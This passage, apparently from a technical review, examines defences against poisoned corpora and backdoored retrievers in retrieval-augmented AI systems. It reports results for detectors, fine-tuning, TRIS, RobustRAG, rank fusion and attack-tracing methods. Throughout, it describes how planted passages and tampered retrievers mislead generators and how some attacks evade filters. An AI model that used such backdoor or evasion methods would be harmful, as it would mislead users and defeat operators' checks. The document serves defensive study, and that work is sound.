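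Li and colleagues tested detectors on poisoned code and measured recall, the share of poisoned samples that a detector finds. On earlier attacks against code search, activation clustering found 61% to 95% of the samples, and KillBadCode, which looks for words that are statistically out of place in code, found 69% to 100%. Spectral signatures found only 2% to 15%, which contradicts the abstract's claim that existing defences detect the older attacks at consistently high rates. On the VenomRACG attack, spectral signatures found none of the samples, but the other two detectors found 55% to 75%. The paper therefore goes too far in concluding that current defences can't detect this threat. However, recall doesn't count false alarms, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%.

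Studies from 2025 and 2026 report retriever backdoors designed to escape such detectors, and in the published tests this weakened detection without eliminating it.

### Removing a backdoor from a retriever

A developer who suspects that a downloaded retriever has a backdoor might try to weaken it by fine-tuning the retriever on clean data. *Backdoor in the Loop* tests this on the E5 retriever with 27,500 clean examples. The table gives the F1 score of the search agent's answers with and without the trigger. Pruning here means setting the smallest 30% of the weights to zero before fine-tuning.

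| Retriever | HotpotQA, no trigger | HotpotQA, trigger | TriviaQA, no trigger | TriviaQA, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 54.0 | 25.6 | 72.4 | 46.7 |
| After clean fine-tuning | 55.5 | 25.5 | 70.6 | 47.5 |
| After pruning and fine-tuning | 54.2 | 25.5 | 71.7 | 47.6 |

Neither treatment removed the backdoor, though they didn't do much harm to clean queries. Fine-tuning for longer, up to 30 passes over the data, did not consistently improve the results. A third treatment, adapted from work on image classifiers, also failed.

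The contrastive loss likely explains why fine-tuning was ineffective. Few clean queries contain the trigger, and the retriever already handles clean queries well, so the loss does little to change how the retriever responds to the trigger. But fine-tuning did weaken BiasRAG, even after only ten steps.

*RAGuard* (2026) fine-tunes a retriever to rank fabricated facts, contradictions and misleading reasoning lower. It was tested on versions of Natural Questions and NFCorpus in which 5% to 30% of the text is poisoned. The defense is designed for planted passages. Against a backdoor, it has the same weakness as ordinary fine-tuning, because the defender's examples would rarely contain the attacker's trigger. Its effectiveness also depends on how closely the attacker's passages resemble the synthetic ones used in training.

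Replacing a suspect retriever is more reliable than repairing it. Embedding models are small, and many are free, so most of the work is converting the corpus into vectors again. The replacement could also be compromised, so its source matters. A developer can download a retriever from its original publisher and compare the file's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from its contents, with the published one. A match shows that nobody changed the file on the way, but a dishonest publisher could have added a backdoor before releasing it.

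Training data needs the same care as the model. In Clop and Teglia's scenario, the backdoor comes from the fine-tuning dataset, so checking the original model's hash would not detect it. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of AI agents that write code, describes attacks through both poisoned datasets and poisoned models.

### Filters for odd-looking text

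Some of the oldest passage filters look for text that reads strangely. They measure perplexity, which is high when a language model finds each next word surprising:

$$\mathrm{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

If the model gives every word in a passage a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. If each probability is 0.001, it is 1,000. A string of unrelated tokens fitted to a retriever by gradients will usually have very high perplexity, but a false returns policy written by a language model will not.

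Zhang and colleagues compared seven defences against their 13 attacks. On Natural Questions, neither perplexity filters nor filters on the length of a passage's vector changed the attack success rate much. Vector length can reveal text that gets high dot products simply because its vector is long.

Such filters are even less useful when the retriever has been tampered with. If it hasn't been, the attacker has to add something to the passage to make it rank highly, such as a copy of the question or a fitted string, and a filter can detect that addition. A tampered retriever ranks the passage highly because of its altered weights, so the passage can be short, fluent and free of any such addition. In the cathedral attack, the passage is a genuine article that was already in the corpus, so examining its text could not reveal the attack.

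Two stronger defences in the benchmark do more than check how the text reads. TrustRAG re-ranks and filters the retrieved passages by how trustworthy they appear. RobustRAG has the generator answer from each passage separately and combines the answers. On Natural Questions, TrustRAG reduced the attacks' success rate to 0–6%, and RobustRAG reduced it to 11–53%. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that current defences do not give robust protection.

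The benchmark also varies the system under attack. Success rates dropped considerably with larger corpora, probably because a planted passage then has more genuine ones to compete with. More elaborate systems, such as those that search in several rounds or hold a conversation, remained vulnerable. The benchmark leaves out attacks that modify the retriever, so it can't show whether any of the seven defences would stop TrojanRAG. A larger corpus may also help much less when training has moved triggered queries right next to a planted passage.

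### TRIS

*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) places three checks between the retriever and the generator. The first converts the top 50 passages into vectors with a second embedding model, divides them into three clusters and keeps the largest. The second discards a passage if its first 20 tokens largely repeat the question. The third has a language model answer the question from memory, then drops passages that strongly contradict that answer. The recommended setup uses the third check only when the first two disagree.

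The filter was tested against PoisonedRAG, with five planted passages per question, Contriever as the retriever and GPT-3.5-turbo as the generator. For each dataset, the table gives the percentage of 100 questions that received the false answer and the percentage that received the correct one.

| Defence | Natural Questions: false | Natural Questions: correct | HotpotQA: false | HotpotQA: correct | MS MARCO: false | MS MARCO: correct |
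|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | – | 76 | – | 74 | – | 82 |
| Attack, no defence | 67 | 33 | 87 | 13 | 64 | 32 |
| RobustRAG | 2 | 63 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 76 |
| TrustRAG | 2 | 74 | 11 | 57 | 20 | 60 |
| TRIS | 3 | 74 | 14 | 58 | 4 | 76 |

TRIS restores almost all of the lost accuracy on Natural Questions, but on HotpotQA it leaves accuracy 16 points below the level without an attack. HotpotQA questions need several passages, so filtering out a genuine one can make a question unanswerable. The comparison doesn't include TRIS on a corpus with no planted passages, so its effect on accuracy in ordinary use is uncertain.

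Most of the protection comes from the check for repeated wording, which catches the question that the basic version of PoisonedRAG copies into its passages. Used alone, this check cut the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 67% to 4%. When the passages opened with a reworded question, it removed almost nothing. The attack then succeeded for 32% of questions, compared with 45% without a defence. Running the memory check on every passage lowered this to 15% and raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

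When the retriever is backdoored, an attacker's passages don't have to repeat the question in any form, so TRIS's results on the reworded attack are probably the better guide to how it would do against such a backdoor. Bin Munir and colleagues did not test this, and their threat model excludes poisoned training data.

The ablation results on Natural Questions also show whether the checks catch different passages. Without a defence, 67% of the attacks worked. Clustering alone reduced this to 33% and the wording check alone to 4%. If the two worked independently, using both would leave 67% × (33/67) × (4/67), or about 2%, and the measured figure was 3%. The version of PoisonedRAG fitted to the retriever with gradients succeeded about 74% of the time without a defence, 57% with clustering and about 71% with the memory check. Using both would leave 55% if they worked independently, but the measured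 figure was 28%. Clustering removes some planted passages, which may make it easier for genuine ones to outweigh the rest once the memory check has removed a few more. Some of these figures come from incomplete runs, so the exact size of the gap isn't reliable.

Adding the memory check to clustering and the wording check raised the share of basic attacks that still worked from 3% to 9%, because the memory check sometimes threw out genuine passages.

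### Rerankers, keyword search and second retrievers

A reranker from a different publisher than the retriever shouldn't respond to the trigger, and it would almost certainly rank an article about a cathedral below any passage about the film director in the question. It would help less against TrojanRAG, whose planted passages discuss the question they are meant to answer. A reranker also can't recover the right passage if the backdoor has pushed it to rank 200 and the retriever passes on only the top 50.

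*ProGRank* (2026) proposes a defence that reranks retrieved passages using signals from the retriever itself, without changing their text. This should make it easy to add to an uncompromised system. But if an attacker has tampered with the retriever, they also control the source of those signals.

Keyword search ranks passages without an embedding model. The usual formula, BM25, scores passages higher when they contain the query's words and gives rare words more weight. Many systems already combine it with vector search because the combination finds better results. In the tests reported in *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), a simple combination of the two blocked every attack that planted a pair of documents optimized with gradients, though those attacks don't change the retriever's weights.

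The arithmetic of combining two rankings suggests that the mixture could also help against a tampered retriever. A common method, reciprocal rank fusion, gives each passage $d$ the score

$$\mathrm{score}(d)=\sum_{\text{lists}}\frac{1}{60+\mathrm{rank}(d)}$$

Suppose a backdoor puts the cathedral article first in the vector list, but keyword search doesn't return it. The article scores 1/61, or 0.0164. A passage that ranks 61st in both lists scores 2/121, or 0.0165, so any passage in the top 61 of both lists beats an article that appears in only one, even in first place. If five such passages exist, the cathedral article drops out of the top five.

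Mixed retrieval fails to protect against a planted passage that also ranks high in keyword search. PoisonedRAG copies the target question into the planted passage, which is close to ideal for BM25, and a passage planted for questions about Alzheimer's disease will contain the word "Alzheimer's". Repeating a trigger word many times failed in Phantom's vector search but might well work in keyword search. Mixed retrieval is therefore most promising against backdoors that return text unrelated to the question, though nobody appears to have measured its effect on a trained backdoor.

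The same reasoning applies to comparing two embedding models from different sources. An attacker would have to tamper with both, or write a passage that ranks highly in both. The clustering step in TRIS was meant to benefit from this independence. To test whether it did, Bin Munir and colleagues replaced the second model with Contriever, the system's own retriever. With reworded questions, the attack's success rate rose from 32% to 33% on Natural Questions and from 44% to 53% on HotpotQA. With 100 questions per dataset, both differences could be due to chance.

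That result is little evidence about tampered retrievers, though, because the test used a clean Contriever that had not been trained to misrank the planted passages. The rankings from a backdoored retriever and a clean one should differ sharply on triggered queries, with one placing the cathedral article first and the other placing it thousands of positions lower. Rankings from clean retrievers also differ at times, so an operator would first need to measure how much difference is normal before treating it as a sign of a backdoor.

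### Limiting the effect on the generator

RobustRAG tries to limit the effect of a planted passage that reaches the generator. It has the generator answer from each passage separately, then combines the answers by vote. An instruction to insert a link can therefore influence only the answer written from the planted passage, and a false fact gets only one vote. If one of ten passages is planted, three contain the correct answer and six are irrelevant, the correct answer wins by three votes to one.

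RobustRAG needs many more model calls; Bin Munir and colleagues counted 31 to 36 per question. Answering from single passages also works poorly for questions that need several facts, which may be why only 5% of HotpotQA answers were correct in the table above. But that figure may be misleading, because the same setting gave 53% correct answers in a smaller test of 30 questions. Lowering the threshold for accepting an answer raised this to 67%, with an attack success rate of 3%. Bin Munir and colleagues could not explain the discrepancy, and they used a simplified version of RobustRAG.

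Voting works only if planted passages are in the minority. If TrojanRAG's planted passages fill all five places in the results, the false answer wins unanimously. A retriever backdoor can therefore make a defence at the generator give false confidence in a wrong answer. *RAGuard* likewise criticises defences that act only on the generator, because they weaken when planted passages dominate the results.

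*TriShieldRAG* (2026) provides some evidence that agreement is a poor guide even outside this extreme case. The system checks documents when they enter the corpus, at retrieval and at generation. Agreement within its panel of judgements tended to go with wrong answers, possibly because planted passages all repeat one false answer, whereas honest passages vary in wording and completeness. Over 100 target questions, the system reduced the success rate of an attacker who didn't adapt to it from 79% to 1%, but measurements showed that it was safe over only half the range of poisoning the researchers had calculated.

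Checking passages against another source avoids counting votes, and TRIS uses the language model's memory as that source. On its own, this check did not lower the success rate of the basic attack (68% with the check, 67% without it). It helped only in combination with clustering. It is also weakest on the questions that retrieval is supposed to answer. Bin Munir and colleagues tried ten questions about events after the model's training, and the check abstained on all ten. It therefore removed no genuine passages, but it left the other two checks to find every planted one, which they did.

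A memory check similarly can't verify a shop's returns policy, which no language model has learned, so the shop would need a trusted copy of its rules for comparison. The check also has nothing to compare when a planted passage contains an instruction but no factual claim, and insecure code may not contradict anything either.

None of these methods deals with a tampered generator. RobustRAG, for example, includes the user's question in each separate call to the generator, so a trigger in the question activates the backdoor every time.

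### Tracing an attack afterwards

*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes a method for finding which text caused a bad answer, without access to the weights of either model. The system records every query, the passages in the prompt and the answer. When someone reports a problem, the method hides one passage at a time and has the generator answer again. If hiding a passage makes the bad answer disappear, the method hides single sentences within it, then phrases, and then keeps halving the phrase to find the shortest piece of text responsible.

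In the shop's case, the operator might learn that one sentence in a customer's complaint caused the false answer about returns. She could delete that sentence and keep the rest. Each round of the search covers at most five passages, five sentences and twelve phrases, so it needs about 30 extra calls to the generator. The search stops after three rounds.

Cui and Liu tested the method with six generators, including GPT-5-mini, on five kinds of poisoning attack, two of which were versions of PoisonedRAG. They report that it balanced finding the responsible text and not blaming harmless text better than the other methods they compared. They exclude attacks in which a tampered retriever or generator is the root cause.

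If the retriever is backdoored, tracing could still find the passage that misled the generator, but deleting that passage would leave the backdoor in place. The operator could then run the recorded query through a clean retriever. If the passage ranks highly only with the suspect retriever, that retriever is probably at fault. Tracing would work less well against an attack that spoils answers by leaving evidence out, because the missing passage isn't in the record.

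Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look for the attacker's chosen answer before the generator replies. Their method, TRACE, measures how much each token in a passage affects the probability of a stock opening $y$ that announces an answer:

$$\mathrm{influence}(x_i)=\left\lVert \nabla_{x_i}\log P(y\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\right\rVert$$

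Here $x_i$ is the vector of token $i$. In the standard setting, TRACE takes the five most influential tokens from each of five passages and keeps a word or phrase that recurs in at least four of them. It then repeats the measurement with that word or phrase in place of $y$ and raises an alarm if influential tokens recur in at least three passages.

TRACE detected an average of 88% of PoisonedRAG attacks across three generators and three datasets, and identified at least part of the false answer in 81%. It raised an alarm for 13% of questions with no attack. If one question in a thousand were under attack, an operator would get about 150 false alarms for every real one. A stricter setting lowered the false-alarm rate to under 8%.

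TRACE's main weakness is that honest passages can also agree. Chen and colleagues tested it on 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, and it raised a false alarm in 20 of 51 trials. It also needs several planted passages that repeat the same answer, so it would probably miss Phantom's single passage or the single document in Clop and Teglia's attack. TRACE needs the generator's weights to calculate the gradients, so it doesn't work with models that a company can reach only through an API.

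TRACE took about one second per question with Llama-3.1-8B and nine seconds with Qwen-3.5-4B. RAGForensics, an earlier method that starts from a known bad answer and queries a language model about the passages, took about nine seconds with Llama and seventeen with Qwen. Chen and colleagues did not test TRACE on a trained retriever backdoor.

### Evidence from real systems

All of the joint attacks described here are researchers' experiments, so they can't show how common such attacks are in practice. Phantom's test on Chat with RTX comes closest to real use, but the researchers planted the file themselves.

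Tran and colleagues describe a demonstration in which Microsoft's Copilot for Microsoft 365 exposed content from a supposedly deleted confidential document. This involved no trigger or tampered model, but it shows that a widely used product can reveal retrieved text to people who shouldn't see it, and that deleting a planted document may not immediately remove it from every index.

Victims might also fail to recognise a joint backdoor. To a user, a triggered false answer looks like an ordinary language model mistake, and it disappears when someone asks the question again without the trigger. An operator who doesn't record the retrieved passages can't later tell the attack from an ordinary mistake.
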